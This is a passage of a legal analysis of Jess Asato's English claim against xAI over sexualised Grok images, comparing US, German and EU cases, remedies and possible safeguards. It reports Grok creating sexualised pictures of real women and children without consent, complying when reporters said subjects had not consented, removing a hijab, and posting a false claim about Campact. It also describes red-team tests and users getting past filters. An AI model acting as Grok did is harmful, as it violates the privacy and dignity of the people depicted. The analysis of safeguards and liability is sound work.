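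The most useful detail for Asato may be that, in the passage on jurisdiction, the judge relied on xAI's own European privacy policy, which named the company as the controller of personal data about people living in the Netherlands. Jahangir says the court applied the logic of *Russmedia*, the EU ruling about the false advertisement, but the judgment does not mention that case. If xAI's policy includes the same statement about people in the UK, it would be hard to reconcile with the company's argument that users determined the prompts. xAI could reply that the policy describes how it handles its customers' data, and that Asato does not appear in these pictures as a customer.

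### Section 230 and "another" provider

In the United States, the first obstacle to suing over online content is usually Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a fake nude picture of a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the poster but usually not the forum.

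Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A picture can therefore have several providers, and the law protects xAI only if Grok's pictures come entirely from someone else.

xAI's best argument is that they come from users, who choose the target and describe the picture. It can cite *Fair Housing Council v Roommates.com* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, said that a website does not become responsible for content by giving its users "neutral tools". xAI used almost the same words about Grok when it sued Terry Harwood.

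But the website in that case, Roommates.com, lost part of its protection. It matched people looking for shared housing, and it required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and used the answers to sort them. The court decided that a service is responsible for content if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. When Grok turns a photograph of a clothed woman into a picture of her undressed, it creates the part she objects to.

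During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content that AI generates. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law as members of Congress, have said much the same. These are only their views, but they fit the wording of the law better than xAI's argument does. That argument is weakest where Grok added sexual details by itself, but Grok also created the picture where a user asked for every detail.

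Claimants can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let them sue because they were treating Snap as the designer of a dangerous product, not as the publisher of anyone's messages.

The hosting exemption raises a similar question for an English judge about whether a user "provided" the picture. An American ruling that Grok's pictures are partly xAI's own information would support Asato's answer. But the ruling would not make xAI liable, because a company that loses Section 230 protection can still win on other grounds.

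The Ninth Circuit (2026) also made it harder for companies to use Section 230 to stop a case early. A trial judge had refused to dismiss several claims against Meta, and the court decided it had no power to hear Meta's immediate appeal. If a Californian judge refuses xAI this protection, the case will ordinarily continue to the exchange of evidence.

That could indirectly help Asato. American courts often keep such documents confidential, but any that became public could help her lawyers frame their own requests. A federal law also lets people involved in foreign court cases ask an American judge to order a company in that judge's district to hand over evidence, though the judge can refuse.

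### Grok as a defective product

On 23 January, Berger Montague filed the first large American case over the images, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), in California. It is a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many others. The plaintiffs claim, among other things, that Grok is a defectively designed product and that xAI was negligent. They allege that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls but chose to "capitalize on" public demand for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

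The case now has four plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Three are X users, one of them a man, who found altered pictures of themselves on the platform in early January. The fourth is a South Carolina woman who says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. Nobody shared those pictures on X, so her claim depends on Grok having made them. A ruling on her claim would inform the English case, in which xAI's responsibility for making a picture is harder to establish than its responsibility for publishing one.

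No published report mentions a decision on whether the claims in this case, or in any other American case over Grok's sexual images, are legally sound. The reported rulings are about where and when the cases will continue. On 28 September, Judge Casey Pitts refused xAI's requests to pause the Doe case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas, as Law360 reported in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

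The closest ruling on the merits is *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother blamed the company's chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. However, the company had not relied on Section 230. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed the decision.

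Asato has no product liability claim, and English law on defective products mainly covers death, injury and damage to property. Any findings about the safeguards xAI could have built could be more useful to an English judge, because they would also be relevant to Article 25 of the UK GDPR.

A newer case resembles Asato's more closely. On 18 November, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in California. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), several accounts replied to her photograph with requests, and Grok posted the results beneath it. Some pictures showed her in swimwear, and one removed her hijab, which she says targeted her religion. She also alleges that after she complained, the images were at first hidden only from her. If she proves that, the companies would find it hard to argue that they handled her complaint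 in good faith.

Her claim about the hijab also shows why nudity is a poor measure of harm. A picture of a woman's uncovered hair can violate her privacy if she keeps it covered in public. An English judge could accept this under the *Murray* test, which considers the effect on the claimant. But the allegations are unproven, and an American complaint has no authority in English courts.

### Ashley St. Clair and the fight over Texas

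xAI has spent much of its effort in these cases on where they should take place. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January over sexualised pictures of her. Her lawyers argue that Grok is an unsafe product and a public nuisance. xAI then sued her in Texas, on the grounds that she had broken its terms of service by suing elsewhere. In August it asked the Texas court to keep that case alive, Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported.

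A New York judge had already decided to transfer a case like hers to Texas. In July the judge refused to delay the transfer while the plaintiff asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). Mealey's does not name the plaintiff, but the details match St. Clair's case.

xAI has had less success in San José. On 13 August Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to move a separate privacy case, *Skaggs v X.AI*, because neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen had drawn enough attention to the terms. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026) explained that she did not consider the privacy claims themselves. In the Doe case, xAI said that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms. It also pointed out that three judges in the same district had enforced X's clause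 requiring people to sue in Texas.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice of court is "a form of judge shopping". X is headquartered in Texas, but outside the district it chose. One of the few federal judges in Fort Worth has handled two Musk-related cases, and his 2023 financial disclosure listed Tesla stock.

These disputes are about whether someone accepted a contract, so they would not help an English judge decide who is responsible for a picture. They do affect how soon an American judge will consider that question, and whether a court in California or Texas answers it first.

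### Images of children

In *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in San José on 16 March over sexual images that somebody had made from their school photographs. Two were still under 18. A claim about children is simpler in one respect, because the company cannot argue that a different user might have had the child's consent.

xAI has given the same answer as in London. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, writes that the company denied responsibility in this case and two others, saying that users had generated the images. A Wisconsin woman brought one of the others, over an image based on a photograph from her middle school graduation.

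The third is a proposed national class action by a California woman who was abused as a small child. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of that abuse. She also alleges that the company feeds Grok's own abusive output back into training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. xAI can't answer a claim about training by blaming users, since it chose the training material. But the woman has to prove that the material included images of her, much as Asato would have to prove that xAI trained Grok on pictures of her.

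Section 230 does not prevent federal prosecutors from enforcing criminal law, including the laws on child abuse images. American courts have generally refused to extend this exception to victims' civil claims, so the teenagers may still have to show that Grok's pictures are xAI's own content or that their claims are about Grok's design.

An English judge could learn from these cases whether filters that work for children would also have protected adults, but an obstacle is that the law treats the two kinds of image differently. In January, making sexual images of children was already a crime, but creating a fake intimate image of an adult was not yet a crime in England.

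### Claims that xAI misled the public

The city of Baltimore sued in March under consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they were the first American states to sue over the images.

Virginia and Oregon say xAI misled people about Grok's safety and promoted its "spicy mode" without proper safeguards. Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, said xAI and X had repeatedly told consumers they were protected from abuse when they were not. Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, accused xAI of "knowingly" designing a product without "obviously necessary" safeguards.

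To prove that xAI misled people, the states can compare what the company promised with what Grok did, so they do not have to settle who creates a picture. Section 230 is a weaker defence here, because xAI's statements about its safeguards are its own words. The company could reply that it never promised perfect protection, or that general remarks about safety were too vague to mislead anyone. But its lawyers gave specific assurances in Amsterdam, and Offlimits contradicted them with a test on the same day.

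A finding of deception would not decide any part of Asato's claim, because she has not sued as a misled consumer. But if xAI made similar promises to people in Britain, her lawyers could use them as evidence when they ask for aggravated damages.

### Minnesota's law against nudification

Minnesota's legislature put the duty on toolmakers. Its law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from allowing users to create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) reported that companies that break the law could face a large fine. Only one of the 198 lawmakers who voted opposed it.

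xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. The state's brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, answered that state legislatures "are not powerless to stop the tools" behind such images. The trial judge sided with the state and remarked that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. The judge added that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). At the start of October, however, a federal appeals court blocked the law.

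The law would have covered less of Asato's case than its purpose suggests, because a picture of her in a bikini may not show an intimate body part and the video reportedly contained no nudity.

When weighing Asato's privacy against free expression, an English judge could note that xAI did not dispute the state's interest. The appeals court's decision is less relevant because the American Constitution protects speech more strongly than Article 10 of the European Convention, which expressly allows proportionate limits to protect other people's rights.

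### Two German rulings on chatbots' words

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court made an interim order against xAI after Grok falsely posted on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. Campact is funded by donations. The court held xAI responsible for the statement, even though software had written it, because xAI had adopted it as its own by publishing it on Grok's account. xAI risked a fine of up to €250,000 if Grok repeated the claim.

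This is the foreign ruling that best supports Asato's argument about publication, because it concerned the same company and the same account. It also contradicts the comparison with *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica*, in which an English judge decided that Google had not published automatic extracts in its search results. But its support is limited, because German courts have their own rules on adopting a statement and the order was interim. The post was also a false claim of fact, whereas a fake picture that everyone recognises as fake may not amount to one.

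Two months later the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known songs when users asked for them. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The court disagreed, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the system. It also decided that the model contained the memorised lyrics, whereas the High Court had found in Getty's case against Stability AI that an image model did not store its training pictures.

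The point about simple prompts could help Asato with the bikini pictures. A user who types "put her in a bikini" supplies almost nothing of the picture, just as a user who asks for a song by its title supplies none of the lyrics. An English judge might adopt the reasoning but would notice that ChatGPT's users asked for an ordinary thing that OpenAI had no licence to copy, while Grok's users set out to sexualise a woman. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

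### The EU ban on nudification apps

On the day of the Amsterdam ruling, the European Parliament voted for an explicit ban on AI systems that undress people, Jahangir reported. The ban became part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The ban has applied since 2 December and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

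The AI Act's prohibitions bind companies that put AI systems on the EU market or use them professionally there, wherever the companies are based. xAI therefore cannot avoid the ban by running Grok from California. A person who uses an image generator for private purposes generally has no duties under the Act, although national criminal law may still apply. Companies that use a prohibited system risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act gives victims no compensation.

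The ban's effect on Grok depends on how the ban treats products that can undress people in images but also do many other things. Parliament's version exempted systems with effective safeguards against making such images. Under that approach, a general-purpose generator is lawful only if its safeguards work, and prosecutors do not have to prove what it was built for. The British offence of supplying a generator seems to depend much more on the product's purpose.

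An English judge cannot apply the EU ban, which in any case came almost eleven months after the pictures of Asato. But if European regulators accept particular safeguards as effective, her lawyers could point to them when arguing about what Article 25 requires. xAI would answer that safeguards available in December 2026 do not prove what it could have built a year earlier.

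## What the court is asked to order and whether it can be done

Asato wants the High Court to declare that xAI broke the law, award her money on both legal grounds, have every copy of the images deleted, and make xAI change Grok so that it cannot produce any more. Judges regularly grant most of these remedies. An order to change Grok would be unusual, and it is not obvious that any safeguard could do what she asks.

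### The declaration

A declaration is the simplest remedy to grant because it needs no enforcement. A judge can still refuse one, usually because it would only repeat the judgment. Asato could answer that she sued largely to establish who is responsible, and that a payment would not make that clear.

If Asato wins only on the video, the court might declare that xAI misused her private information by publishing it. A declaration that xAI designed Grok unlawfully would need findings about Grok's training, instructions and filters. A judge who can decide the case on publication alone may well avoid making those findings.

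xAI could also offer to settle for money without admitting anything. English costs rules can penalise a claimant who rejects an offer and then does no better at trial, so Asato would have to persuade the judge that a declaration or an order was worth more to her than the sum she turned down.

### How much money she could win

Most of the money would probably come from the privacy claim. In *Gulati v MGN* (2015), a phone-hacking case, the Court of Appeal decided that victims can recover for the loss of privacy itself as well as for distress. Compensation under Article 82 requires actual harm, and awards for distress alone tend to be modest. After the Home Office accidentally published asylum seekers' details online, for example, the High Court in *TLT* (2016) awarded the claimants between £2,500 and £12,500 each. Asato can claim on both grounds but cannot recover twice for the same distress.

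English awards over sexual images have been higher:

- Max Mosley, then the head of world motor sport's governing body, won £60,000 in 2008 after the *News of the World* published secretly filmed footage of him with prostitutes.
- In *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), a man had secretly filmed his partner in the bathroom and put the pictures on a pornographic website. The judge awarded £60,000 for her psychiatric injury and distress, and about £37,000 for financial losses.
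- Georgia Harrison, a television personality, won £207,900 in 2023 from Stephen Bear, who had filmed them having sex without her knowledge and sold the video online.

All three cases involved real footage. According to Computer Weekly, perhaps nobody in the UK has yet won compensation over a sexually explicit deepfake, so a judge would have to decide how a fake compares with real footage. A fake reveals less, but @grok posted the pictures of Asato to a public that already knew who she was. If she wins on the video, an award in the tens of thousands of pounds seems likely, and the milder images would add little to it.

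Aggravated damages are meant to compensate the claimant, not to punish the defendant. English law has a separate and much rarer award for punishment, which press accounts of Asato's claim do not mention. Asato could point to the months in which some posts stayed online, but she would have to show that xAI was responsible for the delay, because X, not xAI, rejected her complaints. She would have a stronger argument based on anything xAI did after her lawyers contacted it.

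SpaceX told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). An award as large as Mosley's would use less than a thousandth of that, too little to affect the company much. This is one reason the order to change Grok matters so much to Asato's case.

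### Deleting every copy

The posts on X are only some of the copies. xAI may also hold the finished pictures on its own servers, along with the photographs and video frames Grok worked from, the rewritten requests, and backups of all of these. Its website, Grok.com, has also hosted users' creations. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the magazine WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women there in June, and that they disappeared after WIRED asked about them.

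A judge can order xAI to delete what it controls, which apparently includes anything posted by @grok. But Asato has not sued X, and a judge cannot make xAI delete a picture that a stranger saved to a phone or uploaded to another website. "Every copy" therefore has to mean every copy that xAI holds or can remove.

xAI has to preserve relevant documents while the case continues. The rewritten requests could be Asato's best evidence that Grok added details, so she would want xAI to delete these records only after the trial and any appeal. Even then, xAI might reasonably keep a digital fingerprint of each image (a short code calculated from it) so that its software could recognise the image if somebody uploaded it again.

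### What section 167 allows

Under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a judge who is "satisfied that there has been an infringement of the data subject's rights" may order the controller, or a processor acting for it, to take or refrain from "steps specified in the order". The order can set a deadline for each step and must be "for the purposes of securing compliance" with data protection law. Asato therefore has to prove a past breach and that xAI was the controller of the processing concerned. Even if she does, the judge can decline to make an order.

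If Asato won only on privacy, the court could not make an order under section 167. It could still grant an ordinary injunction if it thought xAI was likely to misuse her information again.

The main legal dispute over this remedy arises from the requirement about compliance. Article 25 requires appropriate safeguards, not perfect ones, so xAI can argue that an order to make such images impossible would go further than the law does. Asato has a good reply, which is that a controller needs a legal ground each time it uses somebody's data, and a company that produces a sexual picture of her without one has broken Article 6, however careful it was. On that view, an order that Grok must never produce such pictures would only require xAI to obey the law.

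Each argument seems right about a different kind of order. A judge could order xAI not to produce unlawful pictures of Asato, or to install particular safeguards. Her request combines the two, because it asks for "effective and permanent technical measures" but, as far as press reports show, does not specify them. The Act refers to specified steps, so her lawyers will probably need an engineer's evidence about which steps to specify.

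The nearest English precedent is *Mosley v Google* (2015). Mosley relied on the data protection law of the time to try to stop Google showing the newspaper's pictures of him in its search results. Google was willing to remove individual web addresses, but he had to keep finding new ones. The judge let the case go to trial, partly because Google already blocked known images of child abuse and could perhaps do the same with Mosley's pictures. The parties then settled. Software can recognise a fixed set of pictures like Mosley's fairly easily, but Asato wants to prevent pictures that do not exist yet.

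Judges are also wary of orders that they would have to keep supervising. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to stay open until its lease ended. Lord Hoffmann explained that a court can easily check whether somebody has achieved a result, such as repairing a building, but that an order to carry on an activity may bring the parties back to court repeatedly. An order for "permanent" measures would be closer to an order to carry on an activity, because xAI releases new models every few months.

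### An order at trial, not an emergency injunction

Press reports in July described the request differently. JURIST wrote that Asato had filed a request for an order that day, and PYMNTS wrote that she had amended her legal action. MLex's *UK lawmaker Asato seeks court order to stop xAI’s Grok generating deepfakes* (2026) and the Reuters report that GDN Online carried said only that new court filings showed she was seeking an order.

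The last description fits the procedure best. The new filing was the particulars of claim, which normally end with a list of the orders the claimant wants if the claim succeeds. It added detail to a request Asato had made in June. No report mentions the separate application that an interim injunction would need.

Asato would have had some difficulty getting an interim injunction. By July the images were six months old, which would have made it hard to argue that the matter was too urgent to wait for trial. When an order might affect freedom of expression, the Human Rights Act also usually requires the claimant to show that she is likely to win at trial. And she would have had to promise to cover xAI's losses if the injunction turned out to have been wrongly granted.

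Asato's solicitor, Ravi Naik, told reporters that she wants an order to bring the systems into compliance "if xAI refuses to do so", according to The Next Web. This suggests she might accept a voluntary change. xAI could give the court an undertaking, a formal promise that is enforceable in the same way as an order.

xAI says Asato is not entitled to the order, but Claims Journal's account of the defence gives no reasons. The rest of the defence supplies an obvious one, since without a breach of her data protection rights the court has no power under section 167. xAI could add that it has removed the images that broke its terms and has since improved its safeguards, so that an order is unnecessary. It might also say that nobody could guarantee compliance, as it told the Amsterdam District Court.

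### The January restrictions and how well they worked

X and xAI introduced their restrictions in stages. On 9 January they announced through Grok that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. This was partly meant to let the company identify users by their card details, but the deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune that users could easily give false information or use temporary payment methods.

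On 14 January X's safety team announced two further rules, quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The first, which applied to every user, was meant to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The second blocked people from generating such images through the Grok account and Grok in X, but only in countries "where it's illegal". Taken literally, the second rule may not have covered Britain at first, because creating a fake intimate image of an adult did not become an offence there until February, and a bikini picture may not count as intimate even now.

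The new rules mostly applied to X. PBS reported that week that the standalone Grok Imagine app was still generating explicit images. xAI later told the Amsterdam court that it had tightened its safeguards worldwide by 20 January. The judge noticed that the measures xAI described covered Grok on X and the grok.com chatbot, but apparently not the app.

In the most informative test, nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented. The first round ran from 14 to 16 January and the second from 27 to 28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

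| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. They tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all refused every time.

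The second round matters more for judging xAI's safeguards, since the first took place before the date that xAI later gave the Dutch court. Grok complied less often in the second round, but Reuters could not tell whether the company had changed something or the difference was random, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. With samples this small, a gap of that size would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The test also does not show how often ordinary users get such images, because the reporters chose their requests to see what Grok would accept and did not ask for full nudity.

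Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing images in such large numbers. That is an important improvement for Asato, because her complaint is largely about what @grok posted in public. But the other three chatbots refused, which suggests that xAI could have done much better in private conversations too.

Later reports are mixed. NBC News found in April that users were still getting past the restrictions to make sexualised pictures of women, many of them pop stars or actors, although the number of Grok's sexualised deepfakes on X seemed to have fallen significantly. WIRED found dozens more images and videos in June. Around the same time, Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked, according to preliminary findings reported by InternetUA. None of these reports gives a failure rate, so they show that users could get past the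 safeguards but not how often.

xAI described its current system on 23 November, when Virginia and Oregon sued. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes its statement that classifiers "screen every prompt before an image is generated and check every output after". xAI also said that it keeps adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics. If this is accurate, xAI already runs checks at the points where a safeguard for Asato would go, which makes it harder to argue that one would be too expensive. However, the statement promises to refuse "explicit" images of real people, and the bikini pictures may not be explicit.

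### Refusing requests that name her

The easiest safeguard to build is a list of names. xAI could block Grok from making any picture, or any sexual one, when a request mentions Jess Asato or her account. Other developers have already taken similar steps. Stability scanned prompts for celebrities' names, and OpenAI let public figures opt out of being depicted when it released a new image generator in March 2025.

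This would stop a user who types her name into the Grok app without attaching a photograph. It would miss many requests of the kind users made in January, because somebody replying to a woman's photograph can just write "her". xAI could catch some of those by also checking whose post the user is replying to, but that check wouldn't catch a photograph that the user has saved and uploaded again.

A total ban on Asato's name would also block lawful pictures, including political cartoons. Her name is uncommon, but the same filter for an MP called John Smith would affect thousands of other people.

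### Recognising her face

Face matching fills most of that gap. The software turns a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and treats the face as Asato's if the template is close enough to a stored one of hers. xAI could check both the photograph a user uploads and the picture Grok produces, and the second check would also catch a picture made from a written description. YouTube began offering a related service to many of its creators in October 2025. Creators supply identification and a short video of their face, and the software looks for AI-generated videos that use their face.

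Matching can fail if the face is turned away, partly hidden or drawn as a cartoon. It also sometimes matches the wrong person, and does so more often for some groups than others. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search their database of custody photographs. It reported in December 2025 that, at one setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. xAI might use different software or a different setting, but it would have to check for the same problem.

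Using face templates is also legally difficult, because a template that identifies somebody is biometric data, which Article 9 of the UK GDPR protects as strictly as information about a person's sex life. Asato can give explicit consent for her own template. But the software would have to make a template of every uploaded face to check whether it is hers, so it would process biometric data about everyone whose photograph it checked. In *Bridges* (2019), a case about police cameras, the High Court decided that scanning passers-by in this way counts as processing their biometric data, even when the software deletes it almost immediately.

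xAI would therefore need another legal exception for all those people. One covers some processing that is necessary to prevent unlawful acts and serves a substantial public interest, and a court order would help xAI to rely on it. The company could reduce the intrusion by checking faces only when somebody asks for a revealing edit, and by deleting every template except Asato's straight away. It would still have to keep hers for as long as the order lasted, which is an odd result for a case about a company's misuse of her data.

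### Refusing revealing edits of anyone real

The biometric problem does not arise if Grok refuses to undress or sexualise any real person. The software then only has to detect whether a photograph seems to show a real person and whether the edit would expose or sexualise them, without identifying them. X announced roughly this rule in January, and the refusals in Reuters' test suggest that other developers were already enforcing something like it.

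The rule would block innocent requests, such as a swimwear shop editing a picture of its own model or somebody retouching a holiday photograph. It would also block some edits of people who do not exist, because software cannot reliably tell a photograph from a realistic generated picture.

The definition of "revealing" determines which images such a rule misses. In October the Guardian gave several chatbots a picture of an AI-generated woman in a hijab. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that Grok refused to remove her dress but removed the hijab, calling this a "relatively straightforward" change. After refusing to remove the dress, Grok offered a less explicit edit that might turn it into underwear. Grok's responses evidently depended on how much skin each edit exposed. A rule based on exposed skin could easily miss the video of Asato, which reportedly contained no nudity.

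This safeguard protects everyone, but section 167 is about the rights of the person applying, so a judge might hesitate to order the redesign of a product used by millions of people because of one claim. However, a general rule may be the least intrusive way to protect Asato, since protecting only her would require the software to recognise her.

### Removing her from the model

Researchers have also tried to remove what models have learned about particular people or things, a process called unlearning. A developer can retrain a model without the relevant pictures, or adjust a finished model until it no longer responds to a name.

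This would not prevent most of the pictures Asato complains about. A model that alters an uploaded photograph does not need to have been trained on pictures of the woman, because the photograph shows what she looks like. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo, Bogen and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that removing information from a model does not guarantee that it will stop producing related output, because it can generalise from other material or use what the user supplies.

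Adjusting a finished model is not very reliable either. Lu, Kriplani, Gandikota and colleagues tested several methods in *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (2025) and found that models that seemed to have lost a concept could sometimes still produce it, for instance when given part of a picture. The adjustment can also make the model's pictures of similar people worse, and xAI would have to repeat it for every new model.

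Asato's request that xAI stop training on her data is more practical, at least for future models. xAI could exclude her posts and any pictures captioned with her name. Finding uncaptioned pictures of her would again require face matching, this time across the whole training collection.

### Why "cannot" is harder than "reasonable steps"

As an example with invented numbers, suppose users try 10,000 times in a year to get a sexualised picture of Asato, and xAI runs three checks one after another.

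| Check | Share of attempts it misses (invented) | Attempts still getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Request filter | 5% | 500 |
| Face match on the source photograph | 4% | 20 |
| Check on the finished picture | 10% | 2 |

Together the checks stop 99.98% of attempts. Most people, and probably a judge, would call those reasonable steps. But an average of two pictures still get through during the year, and the chance of at least one getting through is about 86%. If the order says that Grok "cannot" make such a picture, xAI will probably breach the order. xAI would have a 99% chance of a year without failures only if the checks together missed no more than about one attempt in a million.

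The real result could be worse, because the table's figures are correct only if the checks fail independently. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 attempts come from people who have learned how to disguise what they want, and half of those attempts get past all three checks. Then about 50 pictures get through, even though each check works as well as before on ordinary requests.

Stricter checks also affect other people. If Grok compared five million faces a day with Asato's and wrongly matched one in 100,000, it would mistake 50 other people for her every day. The 10,000 attempts come to only about 27 a day, so roughly two thirds of the matches would be wrong. That would be tolerable if Grok only refused a revealing edit, but much less so if xAI suspended accounts or called the police because of a match.

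A workable order would probably require xAI to take specific steps rather than guarantee that Grok cannot make sexualised images of Asato. The judge could require xAI to block such edits by named methods, remove any picture that gets through within a day of hearing about it, apply the same checks to every new model and pay an independent expert to test them twice a year. Asking for a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent is now a crime in England, but Asato can give the expert permission. xAI would break the order if it neglected these steps, but not merely because a determined user found a way round them.

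### Enforcing the order against an American company

A company that disobeys an English court order can be in contempt of court, and the judge may fine it, seize its assets or imprison the directors responsible. Asato would have to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, which is another reason for her to want a precisely worded order. The Amsterdam judge set a daily penalty in advance, but an English judge would normally set a fine only after finding a breach.

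These powers work best against people and property in England. xAI's owner does other business in Britain, including its Starlink internet service, but English judges rarely let a claimant collect one company's debt from another in the same group. Brazil's Supreme Court, by contrast, froze Starlink's accounts in 2024 to secure fines that X owed.

Asato would need an American court to enforce any order in the United States. Many states, including California and Texas, have laws under which judges generally enforce foreign awards of money if the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant. xAI has filed a defence in London and has not been reported to dispute the court's jurisdiction, so it would struggle to argue later that the court had none. These state laws do not cover orders to change a product, which American judges have much more freedom to refuse. An international convention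 on foreign judgments, in force in the UK since July 2025, would not help because it excludes privacy claims.

xAI could also rely on the SPEECH Act, a federal law from 2010 that stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments unless they meet American standards of free speech. The Act defines defamation broadly enough to include similar claims that false speech caused emotional distress or showed somebody in a false light. Asato would answer that her case is about privacy and the use of her data, not about a false statement. If the Act did apply, the judgment would also have to be consistent with Section 230, and the parties would have to argue in America about who created the pictures after all.

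Asato may never need to go that far, because xAI sells subscriptions in Britain and its owner has investors to reassure, so openly defying the High Court could cost it more than the award. It would be harder to confirm that xAI had complied with the order about Grok, because only xAI can see how its filters are set.

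## What a ruling would mean for other AI developers

A High Court judgment binds the county courts, which hear smaller civil claims, but other High Court judges can depart from it. They rarely do unless they think the earlier judge was clearly wrong. If Asato won, a woman who later sued OpenAI or Google in London would have a strong argument but no guarantee of winning.

Later judges also need to follow only the reasoning that the first judge relied on to reach the result. If the judge held xAI liable because @grok posted the pictures, another judge could ignore any criticism of the model's design. Under *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), one judge's findings of fact are not normally evidence in a case between different parties, so even a second claimant against xAI would have to prove again how Grok worked. She would probably find this easier than Asato did, because lawyers can generally reuse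 documents that were referred to at a public hearing.

If the case settles, there will be no ruling to follow. Lawyers in privacy cases sometimes read an agreed statement in court, but it has no legal authority, and the sum paid is often confidential.

Either side could ask for permission to appeal, and a Court of Appeal decision would bind every High Court judge. This could take years. Getty sued Stability AI in January 2023 and got its first judgment in November 2025. At the same pace, Asato would get hers in spring 2029. Getty has since argued its copyright appeal in the Court of Appeal, according to Law360's *AI Legal News*.

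By the time a court rules, xAI will have replaced the January 2026 version of Grok many times. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2025) reported that the judge in Getty's case called her trade mark findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope", because the evidence did not show that the infringements were widespread or had continued in later versions. A judgment about Grok could be just as narrow.

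### Which of Grok's features are unusual

Image generators reach the public in four main ways. A chatbot can post its pictures publicly, as @grok does, or return them to the user in private, as ChatGPT and Gemini do. A developer can also sell other businesses access to its model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run the model.

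xAI uses several of these routes itself. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before Asato sued, the company told investors that Grok's image and video tools were available on the Grok platform and through an API. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that has sued xAI on behalf of children, also alleges that the company licenses Grok to third parties. A ruling about @grok could therefore leave xAI unsure of its own position on other products.

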